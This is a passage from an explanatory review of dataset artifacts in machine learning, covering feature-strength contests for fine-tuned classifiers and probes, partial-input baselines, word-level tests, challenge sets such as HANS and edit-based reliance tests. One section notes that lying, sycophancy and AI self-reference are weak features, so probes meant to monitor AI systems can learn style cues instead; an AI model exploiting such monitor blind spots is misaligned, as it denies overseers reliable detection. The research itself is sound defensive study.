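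The score for a contest is the log-odds in favour of one feature's answer, averaged over the two test cells. As an invented example, suppose the classifier gives Spanish prose log-odds of 8 nats in favour of the "Spanish code" label, and English code log-odds of 6 nats in favour of the "English prose" label. Both answers follow language, so the average favours language over code by 7 nats.

The study's main claim is that one number per feature, its strength *s*, is enough to predict these margins:

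expected margin of feature A over feature B = *s*(A) − *s*(B)

Chess ratings work similarly, in that each player has one number and the prediction is based on the difference between two players' numbers. The researchers chose the strengths that minimised the squared errors of the predicted margins. Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on differences.

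Such numbers need not exist. If language beat code, code beat tone and tone beat language, no set of strengths could describe all three results. The researchers found very few such cycles. They also tested the formula by leaving out each pair in turn, fitting the strengths to the remaining pairs and predicting the margin for the omitted one.

| | Fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in held-out margins that the formula explains (*R*²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
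| Held-out pairs with the correct winner | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Triplets without a cycle | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Accidental properties of the passages don't seem to explain these results. Length correctly predicted which feature the model learned 53% of the time, and neither topic nor paragraph layout did better than chance. Vocabulary was right about 67% of the time, but some of the features, such as language and code, are partly differences in vocabulary.

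This is good evidence that the preferences form a consistent ranking, but weaker evidence that a developer could predict what will happen with an unfamiliar artifact. When the researchers left out a pair, both of its features still appeared in dozens of other contests, so the test covers new pairings of known features. A feature that has never been in a contest has no estimated strength. Predicting its results requires some other measurement, and the study has one for linear probes.

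### What a probe measures

The measurement is the distance a feature moves the model's average activation. Suppose each passage's activation is a baseline *c* plus one vector for each feature. Spanish adds the vector *a* and English subtracts it, while code adds *b* and prose subtracts it. The four cells then lie at these points:

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | *c* + *a* + *b* | *c* − *a* + *b* |
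| **Prose** | *c* + *a* − *b* | *c* − *a* − *b* |

The training classes are Spanish code and English prose. The difference between their means is 2(*a* + *b*), and the point halfway between them is *c*. A simple probe scores a text by how far it lies from *c* in the direction *a* + *b*, with positive scores meaning "Spanish code". For Spanish prose, the score is proportional to

(*a* − *b*) · (*a* + *b*) = |*a*|² − |*b*|²

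The terms that contain both vectors cancel. If language moves the activation further than code does, the score is positive and the probe groups Spanish prose with Spanish code. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the probe groups it with English prose. The probe therefore follows language in both cells. The activation difference between Spanish and English passages is 2*a*, so the probe follows the feature with the larger squared activation difference. A feature's strength is proportional to that square, so the difference between the two strengths predicts the margin.

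The result holds exactly for a classifier that assigns each text to the nearer class mean, and approximately for the study's probes, which were strongly regularised (penalised to keep their weights small). Real features also don't combine by addition, and averaging over a passage discards the order of its tokens. Even so, measured activation differences described the probe strengths well, including those of odd features such as a random string of characters inserted once.

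The derivation shows that a probe can learn the artifact even when the activations represent the intended rule perfectly. When *a* and *b* point in different directions, a probe trained on all four cells could separate code from prose without error. When the probe is trained on only two cells, nothing in the data favors the direction that separates them, and the larger vector dominates because it is more salient.

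### Why fine-tuning behaves differently

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so *a* and *b* don't stay fixed. Training can amplify a feature that at first has little effect on the activations, and the model can gather information from particular words instead of averaging over the passage. The strengths from fine-tuning and from probing had a rank correlation of only 0.63.

The largest disagreements involved marks that a program had inserted, many of which were much stronger in fine-tuning than their activation differences suggested. The researchers could not establish why, but they suspect attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. A single strange string has little effect on the average over a long passage, but attention can carry information about it directly to the final token, where the model answers. Supporting this explanation,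 activation differences measured at the final token had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the fine-tuning strengths, compared with 0.63 for differences averaged over the passage.

The two methods differed more clearly in another experiment, in which the researchers exaggerated the losing feature, for instance by making every sentence in a passage an outrageous lie. This moved the probe by an average of 0.22 nats toward the exaggerated feature and changed the winner in one of 663 contests. It moved the fine-tuned classifiers by about 3.7 nats and changed the winner in 58% of the near-ties, but not in lopsided contests. In one lopsided contest, a passage in a flat tone claimed that an emperor named Neptune VII had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic. The classifier, trained on examples in which emotional tone went with lying, put this passage in the unemotional, truthful class with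 log-odds of 5.6 nats.

The signal for lying is weak apparently because the model's average activations change little with the truth of a text, at least in a model this small. If the main reason were that a single false claim gets lost in the average over a long passage, filling the passage with lies should have helped the probe much more than it did.

### Which features win

Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, and the choice between Spanish and English were among the strongest features. Both affect a passage throughout. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This largely held in a model with 27 billion parameters, although harmfulness became more competitive there.

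The ranking depends somewhat on which layer the probe's activations come from. Language was strong in the early layers and especially in the last ones, but fell sharply in the middle. Whether a passage argues for a thesis showed the reverse pattern and came close to the top in the middle layers. That fits the common view that middle layers represent more abstract properties of a text. But lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference stayed near the bottom at every layer.

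These are the features a safety monitor most needs to detect, so their weakness makes it riskier to train a monitor on artificial examples. However, the contests don't show how much of the weakness comes from salience and how much from capability. A small model may fail to recognise many ordinary falsehoods, and it would then follow the artifact for the same reason an ideal learner would.

The ranking mostly held when the training format changed. When the researchers presented the same task as a chat, the same feature won in 91 of 100 pairs. In tests on an earlier set of 21 features, they trained the model to behave differently on the two classes, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. In pairs with a clear winner, the behaviour followed the same feature that a classifier had learned. The ranking was less useful when six features varied together, and fine-tuning and probing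 then agreed less well. This exception may be important because real datasets usually contain many artifacts at once. A feature's strength also doesn't fully determine what a classifier learns, because conflicting examples and, for fine-tuning, a prompt that names the intended feature can both change the result.

### Reversals and collapses

For some pairs of features, which one the model learned depended on which diagonal of the grid supplied the training data. This shouldn't happen if each feature has a single strength. The model learned mood when the researchers fine-tuned it to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when they used confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones. Similar reversals occurred between sycophancy and hedging, sycophancy and the use of parentheses, and argumentative structure and an inserted string.

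The derivation for probes explains why they almost never reversed. Training on the other diagonal changes the probe's direction from *a* + *b* to *a* − *b*, and a test text at *c* + *a* + *b* then scores |*a*|² − |*b*|², the same as before. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the preferred feature stays the same. Reversals were more common when two features overlapped in the model's activations, but some overlapping pairs didn't reverse, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which pairs would.

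When the two features were closely matched, the model used neither in about 40% of fine-tuning runs and gave the same answer to nearly every passage with high confidence. An ideal learner would not have this problem, since either feature alone predicts every training label. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

The scoring method can hide a collapse, in which a classifier gives the same answer to every input. If a classifier always answers X with log-odds of 10 nats, it scores +10 for language in one test cell and −10 in the other, so its average margin is zero. A classifier that weighs both features equally would also average zero. Developers who use this method should therefore look at the two cells separately, and should train more than once when the two features are closely matched.

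### How reliable is the study?

The researchers say that a human chose the experiments and wrote the text, but AI tools did most of the work and often misunderstood instructions. They checked the work mainly by reading the tools' reports, running an automated reviewer and confirming that the code reproduced the main numbers. Nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

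Their greatest concern is the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly all of them, so a feature's strength partly reflects how that model expresses it. A lie written on request may leave different traces from one a model tells in the course of its work. This problem affects the derivation for probes less, because the derivation describes a probe's selection among whatever activation differences the texts produce. It has more effect on the position of lying near the bottom of the ranking, and testing that position properly would require passages from other sources.

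## How can we tell that a dataset contains an artifact?

A developer must know which features correlate with the labels before comparing the strengths of any two. Reading the examples rarely reveals these features, because each example can look natural and have the right label while the pattern appears only across thousands of examples. Several kinds of audit search for such patterns using only the data, so a developer can run them before training the intended classifier.

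### Hiding part of the input

One way to tell is to remove a part of each input that the intended rule needs and train a classifier, called a partial-input baseline, on the rest. If the classifier does better than guessing, what remains of the input contains cues to some of the labels. Niven and Kao did this by training BERT on warrants without the claim and reason.

The best-known examples come from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). To build SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). The instructions included examples for a caption about two dogs running through a field: "There are animals outdoors"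 for entailment, a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral, and one about the pets being on a couch for contradiction.

Nobody can tell whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption without reading the caption. A classifier given only the hypotheses should therefore do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that uses only words and word pairs, and it labelled 67.0% of SNLI hypotheses correctly. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, where the most common label would score about 35%.

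The workers had apparently relied on a few quick tricks. Besides negating and deleting words, as in the survey by Du and colleagues, they sometimes contradicted a caption by writing that somebody was sleeping. They wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose or an adjective, which made the sentences longer, and half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. They often wrote entailed sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most closely tied to entailment.

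Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same audit on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, their hypothesis-only network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system that used both sentences had reached 80.6%. On the other four datasets, it gave every example the same label.

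One of those four failures shows how little a weak baseline's failure can prove. Each premise in that dataset contains an ambiguous pronoun, and each hypothesis repeats the whole premise with the pronoun filled in, correctly or incorrectly. One hypothesis is "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", which a person can see is wrong without the premise. The network scored 49.95% because it couldn't use the information in the hypothesis.

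The baseline is also a better standard of comparison than chance. In the second round of the dataset that *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced, a model given only the hypothesis scored 42.6%, far less than such models score on SNLI. The same model scored only 43.3% when given both sentences, so that score was no evidence that it could use the premise on those examples.

### Testing one word at a time

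A partial-input baseline can show that a cue exists without identifying it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test for individual words. They start from the assumption that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry information about the label, because context can always change what the word contributes. A review can use "amazing" sarcastically, for instance. They call tasks that fit this assumption competency problems. In such a task, every word should appear equally often with each label, and the test measures how far a word departs from that:

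*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and *p*₀ is the expected share, which is one third in SNLI. The result, *z*, is the number of standard errors between the observed share and the expected one. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so an ordinary threshold would flag hundreds of them by chance. The researchers therefore divided a 1% significance level by 28,000, which puts the threshold at a *z* of about 5.

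Three invented words show how the test works:

| Occurrences (*n*) | Share with one label (*p̂*) | *z* | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 4.5 | No |
| 1,000 | 40% | 4.5 | No |
| 10,000 | 40% | 14.1 | Yes |

Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a balanced dataset depends only on *p̂*. Without a correction for rare words, that measure ranks the first word highest and the other two equally. The *z* test also detects common words that lean only slightly toward one label. In SNLI, "to" and "for" had the highest scores for the neutral label, probably in part because workers often added a purpose when writing neutral sentences.

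Gardner and colleagues model the bias as writers discarding examples. Suppose there are two labels, and whenever a writer thinks of a negative review containing "amazing", the writer drops it with probability *r* and starts again. The share of positive labels among examples with "amazing" is then 1/(2 − *r*), so *r* = 0.2 raises it from 50% to about 56%. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change that share, but *z* grows with the square root of *n*. Larger datasets will therefore have more flagged words even if their writers are no more biased, so a developer comparing datasets should look at *p̂* as well.

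The main objection to this test is that many single-word correlations are legitimate. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a set of reviews by people who like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label, so the test treats them the same way. But changing "pizza" to "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. In Eisenstein's small model of such reviews, every word is uncorrelated with the label only if reviewers like all foods equally and negate exactly half of their phrases in both positive and negative reviews. Real text will almost never be that balanced. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) also separates features that have no bearing on the label from those that do, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

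Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for simply sorting reviews. They are concerned with datasets meant to test whether a machine understands language, and the assumption is more reasonable for those. A developer can best use the test to list possible artifacts. Someone who knows the intended rule still has to decide which of them are actual artifacts.

A dataset can also pass the test and still allow a shortcut. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so every *z* is zero. But a classifier could memorise the four phrases, and would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

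### Classifiers that see only the surface

Another approach is to train a simple classifier on only a few surface statistics of the text. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) applied it to TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. The current version has 790 questions, each with a true and a false answer. The paper described each answer with six numbers: how many negations it contains, whether it opens with one, how often it hedges, how many words it has, the average word length, and how varied the words are. It then trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) on these numbers and tested it on unseen questions.

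The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly without reading the questions. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true answer above a random false one, was 0.715, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of its advantage over guessing came from two negation features, and the AUROC fell to 0.592 without them. The researchers warn that this cue is partly legitimate, since the right answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. The cue is still a problem because a lie detector trained on these pairs could learn to recognise denials.

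They tested that danger with 131 new pairs on the same topics, in which the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length. The six-number classifier got every pair wrong. They also trained linear probes on TruthfulQA using activations from nine language models, and five of the nine scored below 50% on the new pairs. The probe on Llama-3.2-3B scored 27%, compared with 63% on pairs that a model had written without instructions about style. Training this probe on only 476 better-balanced TruthfulQA pairs raised its score from 27% to 45%, still below chance, so it had probably picked up other misleading cues too.

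The same six numbers revealed larger problems in other benchmarks. On HaluEval QA, where the task is to spot made-up answers, the AUROC was 0.973, largely because the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same artifact because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples were copied from HaluEval QA. The AUROC was 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark with model-written false answers, but only 0.509, about chance, on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

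Low scores in this audit are hard to interpret. SNLI scored just 0.591, although two thirds of its labels can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. The six numbers don't measure most of the cues that make this possible, such as the word "sleeping".

### Searching for patterns nobody has listed

These audits need someone to choose what to hide or count. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) automates more of the search. Its method first fits a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences from phrases and words, to the training texts without using the labels. The grammar divides each text into a tree of nested phrases. The method then treats every phrase pattern as a yes-or-no feature and ranks the patterns by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a pattern is present reduces uncertainty about the label.

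In a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, one grammar category contained ratings that reviewers had written in their text, including "3/10", letter grades and stars. A classifier could predict the sentiment from these ratings without using the rest of the review. Mentions of a film's length were a less obvious cue. One group of patterns matched phrases such as "90 minutes" in 1,412 reviews, 76.7% of which were negative.

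For sentence pairs, the grammar builds one tree for both sentences and records which words were replaced, added or deleted, so it can find patterns that a hypothesis-only baseline can't. In the SNLI sample, 91.1% of the 1,235 pairs in which the subject was replaced with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman", were labeled contradictions. Pairs with an added adjective were labeled neutral 72.1% of the time. Someone still has to judge which patterns are artifacts, since replacing "standing" with "sitting" often does create a contradiction.

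The method requires a lot of computation for long texts. For sentence pairs, the amount grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so the researchers left out about 20% of SNLI. The grammar also assumes that one tree can describe both sentences, which works less well when their structures differ greatly.

### A fake-news corpus and its 99% scores

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) combines several audits of a popular collection of real and fake news. Published classifiers often score above 99% on it, which is suspicious because deciding whether a report is true usually takes evidence from outside the text. The collection has 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

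Verma found three obvious leaks:

- The subject field gave away every label, because real and fake articles used different subject names. A classifier that saw only this field had a perfect F-score of 1.
- The tag "(Reuters)" appeared in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- In an ordinary random split, 19.37% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

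Removing the tags and duplicates only slightly reduced the F-score of a logistic regression on words and word pairs, from 0.9935 to 0.9814, with the subject field already excluded. Training on just 543 articles still gave 0.933. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the most weight in the classifier, and the score was 0.926.

The remaining cue was house style. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays predicted real news, while "video" and "featured image" predicted fake news. Because the real and fake articles came from different publishers, publisher and truth are perfectly confounded, and deleting words can't separate them. Separating them would require true and false articles from the same publisher.

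To see whether the classifiers had learned anything about truth, Verma trained three of them on the whole collection and tested them on LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. Their AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and all three were less accurate than always answering "real". Some of the drop may come from the change of format, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, but a classifier that had learned to recognise falsehood should still have done better.

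The choice of test split made a large difference. When Verma trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, the selected linear classifier's average precision (a measure of ranking quality) fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964. House style had barely changed over the period. When the training and test articles had different subjects, average precision fell to 0.9475. Splitting by date is a common way to make a test more realistic, but it would not have revealed this artifact. The audits of the linear classifiers took about twelve minutes on one processor, so computing time is no reason to skip them.

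### How common is the problem in security research?

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers assessed each paper for nine methodological problems, including spurious correlations. They marked this problem in 22 papers, or 31%, but only two of those papers discussed it.

That figure depends heavily on judgement. The reviewers found the problem present in four papers and partly present in one. They rated the other 17 "likely", meaning they thought it highly probable but had no explicit evidence. The survey is therefore better evidence of how rarely researchers discuss artifacts than of how many results are wrong. It cites one clearer case, in which models trained to find vulnerable code couldn't tell vulnerable functions from the patched versions, yet got top benchmark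 scores even after researchers removed the structure of the code.

### What these audits leave open

A weak partial-input baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is free of artifacts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this by adding one code word to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis. Code word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis had B, contradiction if it had F, and neutral if it had D. Neither word alone carried any information about the label, but together they determined it. A model that saw both sentences could score 100% without understanding either, and no baseline restricted to one sentence could detect the artifact.

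The original data contains a milder version of this problem. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. In one test item, that noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in the captions smile at cameras. This is arguably a little world knowledge, but it isn't the inference the dataset was meant to test.

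A model doesn't necessarily use every artifact in its training data. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test examples into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers took this gap as a sign of heavy reliance on artifacts, but the hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons.

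Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models follow only cues in the hypothesis. They took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. In one contradiction, the premise was that a girl was walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis was that she was riding it in a desert. In the new premise she was riding the ox in the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. A model that used only the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction".

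RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the ordinary SNLI data, labelled about 73% of these 300 edited pairs correctly, so it was clearly using the premise. But it had scored 91% on the regular test set, and it got only 42% right when the edit changed the answer from neutral to entailment. The claim in the paper's title is therefore too strong, although some of the drop may be because the edited pairs are harder to judge.

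## How can we tell that a trained model relies on an artifact?

A model can ignore a cue that its training data contains, so auditing the data can't show whether the model relies on that cue. The simplest test of the model itself is to measure its artifact gap, which is its accuracy on aligned examples, where the artifact points to the correct label, minus its accuracy on conflicting examples, where the artifact points to the wrong one.

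Suppose a test set has 900 aligned examples and 100 conflicting ones, and a classifier gets 96% of the aligned examples and 48% of the conflicting ones right. Its overall accuracy is 91.2% (864 + 48 = 912 of 1,000), and its artifact gap is 96 − 48 = 48 points.

That gap may exist only because conflicting examples are harder. A negative film review that contains the word "wonderful" is probably sarcastic or mixed, so it would be difficult even for a classifier that had never learned to associate the word with praise. To separate difficulty from reliance, the developer can again train a control copy of the model on data in which the artifact carries no information about the label. Suppose the control scores 84% and 80% on the same test.

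| Training data | Aligned examples | Conflicting examples | Overall | Artifact gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 48% | 91.2% | 48 points |
| Decorrelated (control) | 84% | 80% | 83.6% | 4 points |

Learning the artifact would not have helped the control during training, so its 4-point gap reflects difficulty. The other 44 points of the original classifier's gap are due to the correlation in its training data. The original classifier would still look better on overall accuracy alone.

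The comparison is fair only if the two training sets are alike in other respects, especially size. It is also imprecise when there are few conflicting examples. With 100, an accuracy of 48% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true gap could easily be 10 points larger or smaller.

### Worst-group accuracy

The artifact gap averages over labels, so it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 100 conflicting examples are 50 harmless texts, of which the classifier gets 66% right, and 50 harmful texts, of which it gets 30% right. The gap is still 48 points, but the classifier misses most of the harmful texts that lack the artifact. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy (30% in this example), which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and artifact value.

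On real data, a model's accuracy in its worst group can be far below its overall accuracy. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic online comments and grouped the test comments by label and by which of eight demographic identities they mentioned. BERT was right on 92.6% of comments overall but on only 59.0% in its worst group. In the same study, BERT scored 84.6% overall on MultiNLI and 62.1% in its worst group, neutral sentence pairs that contain a negation.

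Worst-group accuracy needs a control too, because the worst group may be hard for reasons other than the artifact. It is also noisy because the worst group is often small. For example, there were only 87 neutral pairs with a negation.

### Challenge sets

An ordinary test set may contain few conflicting examples, and under perfect confounding it contains none. A challenge set supplies them deliberately. The best-known one for language models is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built to test three shortcuts they suspected in models trained on MultiNLI. Each shortcut is a reason to assume that the premise entails the hypothesis:

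| Shortcut: assume entailment if the hypothesis is ... | Conflicting example (premise / hypothesis) | BERT on aligned pairs | BERT on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

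The training data favored all three shortcuts. In MultiNLI, 2,158 pairs supported the word-overlap shortcut and 261 contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut for everything else.

For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five sentence templates for which the shortcut gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combined plausibly in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was odd.

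BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test but far below 50% on the conflicting pairs. If these pairs were merely too difficult for BERT, it should have scored closer to 50%, the result expected from guessing. Because every pair in HANS has overlapping words, a model that always answered "entailment" would get similar results there, but it could not have scored 84% on MultiNLI.

Two controls suggest that the conflicting pairs were not simply too hard. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their accuracy was similar when the right answer was "entailment" (75%) and when it was not (77%). After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. This second result is weaker evidence because the added pairs used the same templates as the test. When the researchers withheld some templates from the added data,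 BERT's accuracy on pairs from those templates ranged from 0% to 100%, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the templates.

Results on HANS also depend on the model. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, RoBERTa averaged 80.5% on the conflicting word-overlap pairs, compared with 9.5% for BERT. But RoBERTa scored only 30.2% when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise. A developer who tested only word overlap would have missed most of the problem. The main limit of challenge sets is that each covers only the shortcuts its makers thought of.

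### Removing a feature from the text

Another way to test for reliance is to edit the feature out of a text, keep the right answer the same, and see whether the prediction changes. UNMASK automates this, including the search for features worth testing. On MultiNLI it worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o read 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not". This produced 625 candidates.
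2. The pipeline removed duplicates and repaired or discarded faulty code, which left 172 patterns. It kept those that were associated with a label in one part of the sample and again in a held-out part, and selected ten by how strong and how common the association was.
3. For each pattern, it looked at training examples that contained the pattern but had a different label from the one associated with it. If the classifier predicted the associated label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern, the pattern went on to the final test. All ten did.
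4. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checked the answer.

In one pair, the premise describes Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal built in the pagoda form. The original hypothesis contradicts this using "neither" and "no one knows". The edited hypothesis still contradicts it, but uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead, so a classifier that follows the intended rule should be about equally confident on both.

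The pipeline measures the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label:

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text)

The test counts a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level. The researchers applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, training each model three times with different random seeds. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and the results were the same in all three runs. Five of the patterns show the range of results. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

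| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability | BERT uses it? | RoBERTa uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | Yes | No |
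| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, but the last row, which they cite as evidence, is weak support. The fall of 7.4 points failed the significance test, though it was larger than the falls for two patterns that passed. With only 27 edited examples, the test was probably too small to detect an effect of that size.

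Edits can also change more than the intended feature. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs and judged that five no longer had the original answer, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten changed the answer, even a classifier that always followed the intended rule could score up to 10 points lower. The five cases were borderline, so the true distortion is probably smaller, but it is still large enough to matter when the effects are 7 to 15 points.

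Comparing the two models on the same edits helps show whether the edits changed the right answers. For three contradiction patterns, BERT's probability fell by 7 to 10 points while RoBERTa's fell by less than 3. If the edits had changed many of the right answers, RoBERTa's probability should have fallen further. This check doesn't work for the shared-word patterns, because both models reacted to those edits. Removing shared words also means replacing them with synonyms, which can make an entailment harder to recognise. A control that paraphrased the same pairs but kept the overlap would show how much rewording alone lowers the probability.

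When several patterns occurred in one text, the pipeline usually removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one of them contributed.

Even a clean edit shows only that a classifier uses a feature, so someone still has to decide whether the feature is an artifact. In the toxic-comment data, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, a fall of 67 points, but those words are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. In film reviews, none of the 13 sentiment-word patterns tested had a significant effect. The researchers conclude that the test correctly rejects features that belong to the task. The result may show only that BERT didn't depend on a particular word such as "terrible" when the edited review expressed the same opinion in other words.

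The search also misses most differences of topic and style, because it can find only patterns that fit in a line of code. A search like this would have found only fragments of the house style that Verma's fake-news classifiers relied on.

### What a null result supports

In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) looked for reliance on an artifact and found none. The artifact is in GooseReason-0.7M, a collection of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training models to reason about mathematics, code and science. Its makers hid a passage in a real document and had a language model write plausible wrong replacements, so the right option is always original text and the wrong ones are always machine-written. A model could learn to recognise original text instead of reasoning, although the difference is faint. A classifier given only five surface statistics had an AUROC of 0.562.

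Xin trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for choosing the right letter. The treatment copy learned from the original questions, and the control copy from an equal number of questions in which another model had reworded every option. (For code, that model changed only details such as variable names and formatting.) Both copies then answered several versions of 900 new questions. In the neutralised version, every option was reworded. In the adversarial version, one wrong option kept its original wording. Xin defines the gap as accuracy on the neutralised version minus accuracy on the adversarial version. Unlike the artifact gap, it compares two versions of the same questions.

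| Model | Original questions | Neutralised | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Control | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

The treatment copy's gap is no larger than the control's, and Xin concludes that the model did not exploit the artifact at this scale of training. Accuracy on the original questions is more direct evidence for this than the gap. A model that had learned to spot original text would score well above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, but the treatment copy scored only 0.283 on those questions.

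But the treatment copy had hardly learned to answer the questions by any method. Training lasted just 60 steps, and both copies scored below chance on the neutralised and adversarial versions. The result is evidence against a model picking up the shortcut almost immediately, but it provides very little evidence about whether a model trained long enough to answer well would rely on it.

The gap is also hard to interpret. If we treat the four accuracies behind the two gaps as independent, the gaps differ by 0.6 points with a standard error of about 2.7, so the data can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Each copy was trained only once, which adds uncertainty. In science, where both copies did best, the treatment copy had the slightly larger gap, 0.063 against 0.050.

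The design is also doubtful because the restored wrong option is machine-written, and machine-written options were always wrong in the treatment copy's training data. Xin expected a model that relied on the artifact to be drawn to this option, but such a model would have no clear reason to choose it and might even avoid it. A better test would put human-written text in a wrong option.

### Looking inside the model

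A researcher can also train a linear probe to predict a particular feature, rather than the final classification, from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that feature, but the classifier may not use that information. For example, fine-tuned BERT often didn't use the information in its activations about who did what to whom.

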